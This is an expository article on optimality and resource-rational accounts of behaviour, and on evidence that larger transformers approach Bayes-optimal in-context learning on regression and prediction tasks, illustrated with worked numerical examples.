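# Predicting how larger AI models will behave by relaxing resource limits in optimality accounts

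## Background: explaining behaviour as the best use of limited resources

An optimality account explains a system's behaviour as the best solution to a stated problem, given stated limits on the system's resources. Cognitive scientists have explained human judgement this way for decades, and machine-learning researchers now do the same for neural networks. Such an account also yields a prediction, because if limits keep behaviour from the ideal, a system with looser limits should come closer to it.

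In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on regression. They gave each network a short list of examples in which a hidden formula turned several numbers into one, and had it predict the next result. Single-layer networks did this crudely. Deep, wide networks gave almost the same answers that a Bayesian statistician would compute from the examples, though nobody had programmed any statistics into them. Perhaps scale brings behaviour closer to the ideal on other tasks too. If so, working out the ideal for a task would help predict how models that haven't been built yet will handle it.

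### Learning from a prompt

Those transformers learned each new formula from examples in the prompt alone, without any change to their weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effects do not last beyond the prompt. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually supply the fourth translation.

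The usual account of perfect in-context learning comes from Bayesian statistics, and a commuter's problem illustrates it. Suppose that in some town 80% of train lines are reliable, with a late train one morning in ten, and the other 20% are bad, with a late train one morning in two. A newcomer does not know which kind of line she lives on. Her prior is the probability she gives each possibility before seeing any trains, here 80% reliable and 20% bad. On the first morning the train is late. Late trains are much more common on bad lines, so she should shift to her posterior probabilities, 44% reliable and 56% bad. Her forecast for tomorrow, called the posterior predictive, should weight each possibility by its posterior probability, which puts the chance of another late train at 32%. If she had assumed the likelier explanation was true, she would have said 50%, and over many newcomers that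 habit would make forecasts less accurate.

The examples in a prompt correspond to the mornings, and training supplies the prior. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this reading for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggesting that the model infers a hidden concept shared by the prompt's examples. The case for this reading is clearest with unlimited capacity and pretraining data, where the best in-context predictor is the posterior predictive, as Fan (2026) argues in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. No real network has unlimited capacity or data, so *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses the Bayesian predictor as a reference for testing transformers without assuming that they match it, which seems right.

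### From rational analysis to resource rationality

The method predates transformers. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson complained that his field explained each new experiment with a new mental mechanism, drawn from what he called an "infinite grab bag of mechanisms". In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) describes how Anderson's remedy, rational analysis, avoided this by starting from the problem and leaving the mechanism for later. Rational analysis has six steps: state the system's goals, model its environment, make minimal assumptions about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour, check it against the data, and try again if it fails.

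The data often did not fit. In one standard laboratory task, participants know what mix of marbles each of two urns contains and how likely the experimenter is to pick each urn. They see one marble and report the probability that it came from the first urn, so they have all the information Bayes' rule requires. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* reports a meta-analysis of such studies, in which the fitted model shows people moving in the right direction but giving the evidence too little weight. Exact Bayesian inference also often requires far more computation than any brain can do, since, as Davis points out in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, the number of possible causal structures grows exponentially with the number of variables. Accounts that make only "minimal" assumptions about computational limits therefore leave out the factor that probably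 matters.

Artificial intelligence had run into the same difficulty from the other side. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the move with the best expected result, but no program on a real computer can play like that under tournament rules, because its clock would run out first. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that a machine can actually meet. They write $V$ for the expected value of an agent's performance across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. The perfectly rational agent is the best of all conceivable mappings from observations to actions:

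$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

The bounded-optimal agent runs the best program among those that a particular machine $M$ can run, a set they call $\mathcal{L}_M$:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Some program has the best expected score at chess under tournament conditions on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. The definition makes sense even if nobody knows which program that is.

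Resource-rational analysis brought this idea back into psychology. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, begin with the unconstrained ideal, meaning the behaviour that would be optimal if no resource limit applied. They then list the basic operations a mind might use, put a cost on each, and look for the strategy with the best balance of benefit and cost. In the version that Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give for a single decision, stripped of some notation, the best strategy $h$ is

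$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]\big)$$

where $u$ measures how good the result is.

Bounded optimality defines the optimal agent as the best program that a given machine can run, with no separate penalty for thinking. Slow thinking hurts only through its consequences, such as a missed deadline. Resource-rational analysis does include a penalty for thinking, and applies it to each decision. Lieder and Griffiths connect the two by starting from the best mind that a given brain could run over a whole lifetime, then dividing that lifetime into episodes. Time spent on one decision is lost to the others, and the penalty represents that loss. Both accounts are useful for neural networks. A network of fixed size is rather like Russell and Subramanian's machine, with training as the search for a good program. The length of a model's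 written reasoning seems closer to something with a penalty per unit.

The forecast is already present in this literature. When the costs of computation become negligible, Griffiths and colleagues note, a resource-rational model turns back into the unconstrained ideal. The same textbook's account of the urn task shows this in miniature. Put a price $\lambda$ on moving one's beliefs away from the prior, and the best affordable belief about a state $s$ after seeing evidence $x$ is

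$$q^*(s \mid x) \propto p(x \mid s)^{1/(1+\lambda)} \, p(s)$$

This is Bayes' rule with less weight on the evidence. With $\lambda = 1$, the newcomer whose first train was late would still think her line 64% likely to be reliable. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, her estimate drops to the Bayesian answer of 44%.

Behaviour need not approach the ideal so smoothly, though. Griffiths and colleagues describe an analysis by Vul and colleagues of a decision-maker who judges whether an action will pay off by drawing random samples from the posterior. The best policy is to draw infinitely many samples and always take the best action if sampling uses no resources, but to draw one sample and act on it if each sample uses a lot. Acting on one sample means choosing each action with about the probability that it is right. The best number of samples stayed close to one over a wide range of realistic resource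 requirements per sample, so greatly reducing those requirements could leave behaviour much the same.

Bounded optimality also allows behaviour to change suddenly as resources grow. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. By their theorem for fixed deadlines, the best program for a six-second deadline is the five-second procedure alone. For an eight-second deadline, the best program is the seven-second procedure, which is not a refinement of the five-second one. Davis points out that a non-Bayesian rule of thumb can beat an approximation to Bayesian inference that uses the same limited resources, so the best limited system may not be an approximation of the ideal one.

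There is also no guarantee that real minds or networks make the best use of their resources. Lieder and Griffiths call their approach a "methodological device" and decline to say how resource-rational people really are. Fleig-Goldstein defends it as a way of gathering evidence, in which researchers derive the optimal behaviour, find where people depart from it, and use the departure to discover a resource limit nobody had noticed. This is reasonable, but it has an obvious weakness: a theorist can rescue almost any optimality account by proposing one more limit after the fact. Neural networks allow a harder test. Unlike a psychologist, who can't give a participant twice as many neurons, an engineer can double a network's depth and check whether its behaviour changes as the account predicts.

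### Resources in a trained network

One of the four kinds of resource that matter here is capacity, the size of the network. This is chiefly its depth (the number of layers, and so the number of successive processing steps in one pass) and its width (the size of the internal vectors that each layer works on). Researchers normally increase capacity by training a larger network from scratch. Akyürek and colleagues searched over depths from 1 to 16 layers and widths from 16 to 1,024. In synthetic experiments by Xie and colleagues, larger models learned better from their prompts than smaller models with the same pretraining loss, so capacity can matter even when it makes no difference to the training score.

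Context is the amount of material in the prompt. More context gives the model more examples to learn from, without retraining, as long as the prompt fits within the model's length limit. But more context also improves the ideal. After thirty mornings, both the newcomer and a perfect statistician would be nearly certain about her line. A model that improves with more examples has therefore not necessarily come closer to the ideal.

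Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, for example by writing out its reasoning or making several attempts at the same question. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, measured its effect with a puzzle in which two of up to sixteen candidate variables determine an outcome, and the model must identify the pair from a set of trials. When an ordinary instruction-following model had to give only its final answer, accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the number of variables grew. Models of the same kind did much better when they could write out their steps, though they still slipped on the hardest logical rules. Models trained to reason stayed near perfect throughout. However, a model with compute available may still use it poorly. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six flagship models a set of problems with one shared budget. Five of the six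 did substantive work on more than half of the problems, but only one exceeded 50% on a measure of whether its changes of strategy responded sensibly to new evidence and the remaining budget.

The last resource is training data and time, which includes the number of examples, the variety of tasks and the number of weight updates. Increasing it calls for care because doing so can change which ideal is relevant. A network's prior comes from its training, and a research summary in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) reports experiments indicating that the diversity of training tasks determines which prior the network follows.

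Developers of commercial models tend to increase several of these resources together, so comparing last year's model with this year's rarely isolates the effect of any one. Much of the cleaner evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks, where a researcher can change one thing at a time and calculate the ideal behaviour exactly.

### A weak forecast and a strong one

The forecast that behaviour approaches the ideal has a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that as resource limits loosen, a system's average error falls towards that of the ideal. The strong form holds that the system will come to give the same answer as the ideal in each case, including on inputs unlike those it met in training.

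The newcomer can satisfy the weak form without satisfying the strong one. Suppose she memorises a table of correct forecasts for every possible first week instead of reasoning about kinds of line. Her record for that week will match the Bayesian's perfectly, but the table doesn't cover the second week, so her forecasts for it could be anything. A good test score by itself therefore supports only the weak form. To support the strong form, researchers have to compare answers directly, as Akyürek and colleagues did when they measured the squared difference between a network's predictions and those of textbook methods on the same data. Researchers then have to repeat the comparison on unfamiliar inputs.

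The strong form would help people anticipate systems that have not been built, and so cannot be run or inspected. They can extrapolate benchmark scores, but a score indicates how often a future model will succeed and very little about what it will do when it fails or when the situation is new. An optimality account seems to offer more, because the ideal follows from the task and can be worked out without access to the model. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives some encouragement. It applied rational analysis to small transformers trained on artificial problems, including one about drawing balls from urns. Its formula has three fitted parameters and weighs how well a strategy predicts the data against how complex the strategy is. The formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using their weights,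 even under conditions that had not been used for fitting.

In those experiments the researchers wrote the problem themselves, so they knew both the objective and the distribution of tasks. People forecasting the goals of future AI systems don't have that knowledge. Russell and Subramanian define perfect rationality relative to a utility function, which they treat as external to the agent and as defining the problem that the agent's designer has to solve. Their definition can therefore describe how a perfect agent would pursue an objective only after someone has specified that objective.

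## How the forecast is derived and what it assumes

Deriving a forecast from an optimality account requires a stated objective and a stated resource limit. The first step is to find the best behaviour possible within that limit, and the second is to find the behaviour that would be ideal under the training objective if resources were unlimited.

### The best behaviour on a budget

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for turning observations into outputs. It earns an average utility $\bar u(\pi)$ and uses an average amount $c(\pi)$ of some resource. With a budget of $C$, the best policy is

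$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi:\; c(\pi)\le C} \; \bar u(\pi)$$

A price can do the same work as the budget, as it does in resource-rational analysis:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \big(\bar u(\pi) - \lambda\, c(\pi)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the utility that one more unit of the resource would add at the optimum. It is high when the budget is tight and zero once the budget exceeds what the ideal policy uses. The two versions match as long as each extra unit of the resource adds less utility than the one before. Otherwise, some budgets have no corresponding value of $\lambda$, and the best policy can change abruptly as $\lambda$ falls.

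Gershman, in *The Bayesian brain*, applies this to belief updating and credits the solution to Zhu and Griffiths (2023). Utility and cost are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure (written $D$) of how far one probability distribution is from another. Utility falls as the reported belief $q(s \mid x)$ departs from the exact posterior, and cost rises as it departs from the prior. The best belief therefore minimises

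$$D\big[q(s \mid x)\,\|\,p(s \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, D\big[q(s \mid x)\,\|\,p(s)\big]$$

The solution is a weighted geometric average of the posterior and the prior:

$$q^*(s \mid x) \;\propto\; p(s \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\; p(s)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}} \;\propto\; p(x \mid s)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\; p(s)$$

The last form comes from writing the posterior as likelihood times prior. The two powers of the prior then multiply to exactly $p(s)$, so only the likelihood gets less weight.

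Suppose one urn has 90% green marbles and another has 10%, and a fair coin flip determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A green marble favours the first urn by 9 to 1. With a resource penalty of $\lambda$, the reasoner's odds are $9^{1/(1+\lambda)}$ to 1.

| Price $\lambda$ | Belief in the first urn | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |

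Exact updating uses 0.53 bits here, so a reasoner with a larger budget than that gains nothing from a further increase.

The smooth approach to 0.90 depends on the choice of penalty. A Kullback–Leibler penalty rises gradually as beliefs move away from the prior, so a slightly larger budget allows a slightly better belief. There is no general reason to expect a network's limits to work this gradually, because a network one layer short of what a calculation needs may be unable to do it at all.

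### What training makes ideal

Language models learn by predicting text, usually with a penalty called log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. To see what log loss rewards, suppose that training repeatedly draws a task $\theta$ from a prior without showing $\theta$ to the model, generates a context $c$ of examples from that task, and scores the model's forecast $q(y \mid x, c)$ for the answer $y$ to a new query $x$.

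Now sort all the possible training cases into groups with identical context and query. Within a group the answers still vary, partly from noise and partly because different tasks can produce the same context. If their distribution is $p(y \mid x, c)$, the group's average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, c)\,\log q(y \mid x, c) \;=\; H(p) + D[p\,\|\,q]$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the answers themselves, which no model can change. The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Because $p(y \mid x, c)$ averages over the tasks that could have produced the context, Bayes' rule turns it into

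$$q^*(y \mid x, c) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid c)\; p(y \mid \theta, x)$$

This is the posterior predictive. For newcomers whose first train was late, a forecast of 32% has an average log loss of 0.91 bits, compared with exactly 1 bit for the tempting forecast of 50%.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a proof along these lines in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and note that it applies to any architecture. The proof therefore identifies the best function but does not show that a particular network can represent or learn it.

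*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why nobody has to program the inference either. A Bayesian statistician sums explicitly over the tasks that might have produced the data. Training approximates the same sum by drawing many tasks and hiding from the network which one it has been given, so the network can reduce its loss only by using the earlier examples.

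The grouping argument still works if the penalty is squared error. The best single number for each group is the group's average, so the ideal predictor outputs the posterior mean.

### Bayes risk and excess risk

Even an ideal predictor makes errors, because a short context rarely identifies the task. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these errors from the ones that a better model would avoid. Let $f(x)$ be the true value at the query, $M$ the model's prediction and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the posterior mean. Then

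$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - M)^2\big] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{excess risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f(x) \mid \text{context})\big]}_{\text{Bayes risk}}$$

There is no cross term because $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is already the average of $f(x)$ given the context, so the difference between $f(x)$ and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ averages to zero. Wakayama and Suzuki call the two terms "Bayes Gap" and "Posterior Variance". They measure error against the true function. If they measured it against noisy answers, the error would have a third term that no model or amount of context could remove.

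A small regression problem gives both terms definite values. Let $y = wx + \text{noise}$, where the slope $w$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. The context is a single example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. Least squares, which picks the line closest to the examples, fits this point perfectly with a slope of 2. A Bayesian estimate also uses the prior. In the formula for normal distributions in *The Bayesian brain*, the observation's weight is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Here that weight is one half, so the Bayesian slope is 1.

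The posterior variance is also one half, so the Bayes risk for a new query at $x = 1$ is 0.5. Over many problems of this kind, least squares has an average squared error of 1, which is 0.5 more than the Bayes risk.

The down-weighted rule with $\lambda = 1$ gives a slope of 0.67, which is below the ideal, while a crude method such as least squares gives a slope above it. We therefore can't infer the direction of a model's errors just from the fact that it is limited. Testing on short contexts also helps, because the Bayesian and least-squares slopes are closer together in longer ones. After ten examples at $x = 1$ with an average $y$ of 2, the Bayesian slope is 1.82 and the least-squares slope is still 2, a difference that a modest measurement error could hide.

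Different resources affect different terms. More context reduces the Bayes risk. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) bound the loss from not knowing the task in advance. If the prior gives the true task a probability of one in a thousand, the ideal predictor loses at most about 10 bits in total compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, however long the context. They also prove a two-part bound on the error of a real pretrained transformer. One part falls exponentially with depth, and the other falls more slowly as the pretraining data grows.

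Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on excess risk indicates how capacity and data interact. It applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$m^{-a} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $m$ is the number of learned features, $N$ the number of training prompts, $p$ the number of examples in each, and $a$ a constant that depends on how smooth the tasks are and how many inputs they have. Take $a = 1$ and 10,000 training examples in all. The first two terms add up to about 0.10 with 10 features, 0.02 with 100, and 0.10 again with 1,000. Extra features make this bound lower only while there is enough data to fit them. It is only an upper limit, and the real error of a large network may be far below it. Still, the theory doesn't promise that capacity alone will bring excess risk to zero.

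### Early evidence that networks reach the ideal

Xie and colleagues model each text document as having a hidden concept that sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol from each. A prompt is an unusual document in this model because it strings together unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues proved that the language model's top answer becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, if the evidence about the concept within each example outweighs the confusion caused by joining unrelated examples.

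Their proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that this distribution covers the prompt's concept. Zhang and colleagues object that assuming an exact fit hides how pretraining produces in-context learning, and they consider hidden Markov models too restrictive. The theorem also covers only the top answer. A model could satisfy it while giving badly wrong probabilities, so the theorem supports the weak form of the forecast more than the strong one.

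Xie and colleagues then trained networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning failed in networks trained on a single concept. On the smallest vocabulary, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, and scored 81% and 85% on in-context prediction. This is weaker evidence for an effect of size than the scores suggest, because the 95% intervals overlap, at about 7 points either side for the smaller network and 3 for the larger. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, scored 96%, although it had a quarter of the larger transformer's parameters and a slightly worse validation loss.

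On simpler tasks, a network's behavior can be compared with the exact ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTM-based networks on 14 such tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

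The networks' internal workings also partly resembled a Bayesian's. Mikulik and colleagues could translate a network's memory into the running totals that a Bayesian would keep, and recover nearly the same outputs from them. Translating the totals back into the network's memory was less reliable. They suspect that the networks stored details a Bayesian would discard, such as whether heads came before tails.

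They also loosened a limit directly. They replaced the LSTM with networks that had no memory and saw only a fixed window of recent observations, then lengthened the window. Short windows hurt performance badly. Extending the window to cover the whole episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others it levelled off. Since a longer window supplies the missing observations, the networks evidently lacked something else as well on those tasks.

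Agarwal and colleagues applied this kind of test to transformers, using tasks with too many possible versions to memorise. In one, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. The network receives some of the pairs and predicts the next partner, and the exact posterior gives equal probability to every partner not yet used. In another, the network tracks the hidden state of a five-state Markov model whose probabilities appear at the start of the prompt.

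For each forecast, they compared the network's uncertainty, measured as entropy, with the exact value. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by an average of 0.003 bits on the pairing task, and one with 2.68 million was off by 0.000075 bits on state tracking. They also compared the full distributions, because different forecasts can have the same entropy. On the pairing task, the divergence was below 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) at every position.

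So some networks do reach the ideal on tasks small enough for a researcher to calculate it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the usual conditions for this: the network must be expressive enough to represent the ideal predictor, and training must fully converge.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Whether training finds the optimum depends on more than a model's size. Agarwal and colleagues gave the same tasks to a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention or memory. It was off by 1.85 bits on the pairing task, despite having almost as many parameters as the transformer. An LSTM did about as well as a transformer on pairing, with an error of 0.009 bits, but was off by 0.41 bits on state tracking. Even the transformer result is fragile, since the transformer in their architecture comparison had about 650 times the error of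 their best state-tracker, with about the same number of parameters.

Mikulik and colleagues found that layers only three units wide would in principle be enough for their prediction tasks. They used 32 units because the smallest networks converged more slowly and less steadily. Extra capacity can therefore help by making the optimum easier to find, even when a smaller network could represent it. An account that treats capacity only as a limit on what a network can compute would leave out this effect.

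The forecast also assumes that the objective stays fixed while the limits loosen. After one late train, the newcomer's ideal forecast under log loss or squared error is a 32% chance that the next train will be late. If she gets credit only for calling each morning correctly, she should say that the train will be on time. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but the ideal output is different. New training data can also change the ideal by changing the prior. After pretraining, developers train language models for reward, which replaces the prediction objective with another, though Fan argues that a Bayesian account can cover that stage too.

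A deeper problem is that the average loss does not include contexts that never occur in training, so two models can both be optimal and make completely different predictions in those contexts. Ortega and colleagues illustrate how a finite record can fit rules that predict different things. Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, but the formula $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ also produces those four numbers and then gives 29.

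Agarwal and colleagues, for example, trained their state-tracking transformer on sequences of 20 steps and then tested it on sequences of 50. Its error rose nearly 400-fold but was still small, at 0.029 bits. They also trained a variant with attention switched off in the top two layers. Its error at 20 steps was 0.0016 bits, which would look excellent in any ordinary test. At 50 steps its error was 1.79 bits, on a task where the greatest possible uncertainty is 2.32 bits.

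Wakayama and Suzuki give a partial guarantee for shifted inputs. In their setting, the Bayes risk depends only on the new inputs, and the penalty in their bound on excess risk grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new input distributions. This is reassuring for small shifts in the inputs, but we can infer little from it about unfamiliar tasks. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on concepts outside the five they were trained on, though a Bayesian whose prior covered only those five would also have had trouble.

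Finally, a near-optimal score might come from behaviour quite unlike the ideal, but this is less of a concern for prediction. Under squared error, excess risk is exactly the average squared distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones, so a small excess guarantees close agreement on average over the training distribution. The model could still be far from the ideal in rare cases. For example, an excess of 0.001 could mean an error of 1 on one context in a thousand and ideal answers elsewhere.

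An agent can earn nearly the best possible reward without choosing the actions an ideal agent would. Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards on their bandit tasks rather than action probabilities, because several policies can be equally optimal. Near-ties cause the same problem. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.99, an agent that always takes the worse one loses only 0.1% of the available value but never chooses the ideal agent's action. On familiar inputs, the weak form of the forecast therefore comes close to implying the strong form for predictions, but not for actions.

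### Better value with uneven behaviour

Loosening a resource limit adds new policies and keeps every policy that was feasible before, so the best attainable value cannot fall. The behaviour that achieves this value may still shift in one direction and then reverse as the limit loosens further.

Suppose a weather forecaster sees three equally common kinds of morning sky, with chances of rain of 10%, 50% and 90%. If she can remember only one forecast, she minimizes her expected squared error by saying 50% every day. If she can remember two, she does best to say 30% for the two drier skies and 90% for the wettest, or equally 10% for the driest and 70% for the other two. With three, she can be exact. Her average excess squared error falls from 0.107 to 0.027 to zero, but her forecast for the middle sky is first right, then off by 20 points, then right again. Testing her only on that sky would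 therefore suggest that going from one forecast to two made her worse, even though her overall accuracy improved.

Limited systems can also do best by staying well below a limit. Schwarz, a philosopher, imagines a quantity that we can't raise above 6, where the best value below that cap is 2. Raising it to nearly 6 would bring it closer to the ideal value, which is above the cap, but would make things worse. If the cap rose gradually, the best choice might stay at 2 for a while and then suddenly jump.

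Schwarz thinks the best achievable state may still be the one closest to the ideal, if we measure closeness by features that are valuable in themselves and that are always better in larger amounts. Accuracy on a given kind of input may qualify when accuracy is the objective. Depth, context length and how closely a network's internal steps resemble Bayes' rule do not qualify, because they matter only for the answers they produce.

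### Loosening one limit while others remain

Economists have studied partial approaches to an ideal since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. They considered an economy in which something prevents one condition for an optimum from holding, such as a monopoly that keeps a price above the cost of producing one more unit. *Theory of Second Best* explains that imposing the other conditions is then generally no longer best, even if it is still possible. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* sets out a version of the theory about removing violations of these conditions. When an economy has two or more violations, removing one need not improve matters, and adding another might.

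In the regression problem, correcting one of two errors can also make predictions worse. The Bayesian slope depends on the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance, both of which are actually 1. Suppose a network behaves as if both were 4. The errors cancel out because the ratio is still correct, so the network has the ideal slope of 1. If further training corrects the prior variance to 1 but leaves the noise variance at 4, the weight on the observation drops from one half to one fifth, the slope drops to 0.4, and the average squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

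This is consistent with the rule that extra options can't lower the best attainable value, because that rule assumes everything else adjusts to make the best use of the new option, and in the example the noise variance did not adjust. This seems important for neural networks. Training a larger network from scratch at least allows all of its parts to adjust to the new size. Giving an existing model a longer prompt or more time to reason leaves its weights fitted to the old limits, so there is less reason to expect steady improvement.

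Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, illustrate the tempting inference with the example of a drinker. Experts tell him to attend support meetings, avoid his drinking companions and get rid of his whisky. He can't reach the meetings, so he reasons that doing the other two must be next best because it most resembles the full plan. That may be good advice, but not because of the resemblance. He would need to know that the two steps still help without the meetings.

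Philosophers have looked for cases where moving towards a rational ideal guarantees a benefit. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises a result by Julia Staffel about people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. There is always some way to bring such beliefs closer to coherence that makes them more accurate and reduces the sure losses a bookmaker could inflict.

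Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. She would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't, so she would lose 20p either way. Moving both figures to 50% removes the sure loss and lowers her total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not it rains. Moving to 90% for rain and 10% against would make her just as coherent, but her error would be 1.62 if it didn't rain.

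Staffel's guarantee therefore holds for at least one route to coherence, but not for every route. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person even less coherent. A network that acquires one Bayesian habit may likewise move further from the ideal if the rest of its behaviour is not yet Bayesian.

### Learning from the mismatch

Mismatches between behavior and the ideal can reveal hidden limits. Fleig-Goldstein compares this method to research on gravity. Newton worked out in general which forces would produce which motions, which let him infer the forces in the solar system from the planets' observed paths. Small departures from the predicted paths then became evidence of details missing from the theory. Cognitive scientists can similarly add the limit that would explain one mismatch, derive the new optimum and look for the next mismatch.

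Different explanations can predict the same mismatch. Suppose someone sees the green marble and reports a 75% chance that it came from the first urn. Updating may take effort for her, with $\lambda = 1$, or she may update perfectly but wrongly believe that the urns are 75% and 25% green. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, more marbles won't distinguish these explanations, because both predict 90% after two green marbles and 96% after three.

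Making it easier for her to update would show which explanation is right. If she stops at 75% after one marble because updating takes effort, her answer should move towards 90% as the effort falls, whereas if she is wrong about the urns, it should stay at 75%. The equivalent test for a neural network is to train a second one on the same data and with the same objective, but with more of the resource thought to be limiting the first, and check whether the gap from the optimal answer closes.

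## Greater depth and width: evidence from regression tasks

Linear regression is a good task for testing the effect of capacity because the ideal prediction has an exact formula. In the usual version, from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the weights are hidden. The weights change with every prompt, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples.

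On this task transformers were about as accurate as least squares, but testing the strong form of the forecast requires comparing the predictions themselves.

### From one layer to sixteen

Akyürek and colleagues mostly used inputs of eight numbers and prompts of 40 examples. They drew the inputs and the hidden weights from normal distributions and trained each network for 500,000 steps. To compare two prediction methods, $A_1$ and $A_2$, they gave both the same examples $D$ and averaged the squared difference between their predictions for a new input $x'$:

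$$\text{SPD}(A_1, A_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[(A_1(D)(x') - A_2(D)(x'))^2\big]$$

If one method is a network and the other is the Bayesian ideal, this is the network's excess risk. They also compared regression weights. A transformer doesn't output these weights, but a researcher can fit a linear rule to its predictions for many new inputs and use that rule's weights.

The network with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers and a width of 512. When the examples had no noise, the normalised squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Other simple methods, such as averaging the answers of the nearest examples, matched its predictions much less closely.

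Prompts with fewer than eight examples are the most informative, because many sets of eight weights then fit the examples perfectly. For an example with only two weights, suppose the input (1, 1) has the answer 2. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit. Least squares, in its usual form, picks the smallest weights that fit, which are (1, 1). A Bayesian who knows that the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero gives the same answer. On the eight-weight problems, the network also gave the same answers as least squares.

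With noisy examples, the ideal is a method called ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = \Big(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

$X$ contains the inputs, $y$ contains the answers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\tau^2$ is the prior variance of the weights. The extra term pulls the estimated weights towards zero, more strongly when the noise is large. It disappears when there is no noise, which leaves least squares. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances and compared the network with ridge regression at several strengths. Each time, the strength that best matched the network was the one with the lowest Bayes risk. A network that had learned only least squares would not have shown this pattern.

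They then varied depth, on noiseless examples, and chose the best width for each depth so that the rest of the network could adjust. Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The width needed to come close to ridge regression grew with input size, from about 16 for inputs of eight numbers to about 32 for inputs of sixteen. The ridge-regression network that Akyürek and colleagues designed by hand needs a width that grows with the square of the input size, so the trained networks seem to use a method that needs less width.

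The optimality account that penalizes moving beliefs away from the prior has trouble explaining the middle range. Ridge regression gives noiseless examples too little weight, much as people underweight evidence in the urn task. But the penalty works only by making existing noise look larger, and these examples have none. Measuring resources by the number of gradient descent steps gives a better explanation.

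### Why a layer can act like a step

Gradient descent starts with a guess at the weights, works out which small change would reduce the error on the examples fastest, makes that change and repeats. If all the weights start at zero, then after one step of size $\eta$ on $P$ examples, the prediction for a new input $x_\star$ is

$$\frac{\eta}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} y_i \, (x_i \cdot x_\star)$$

Each example contributes its answer, multiplied by how similar its input is to the new one. This closely resembles attention, in which a transformer compares one position in the prompt with the others and gathers information from those that match. Another layer can then do the same with the part of the answers that earlier layers left unexplained.

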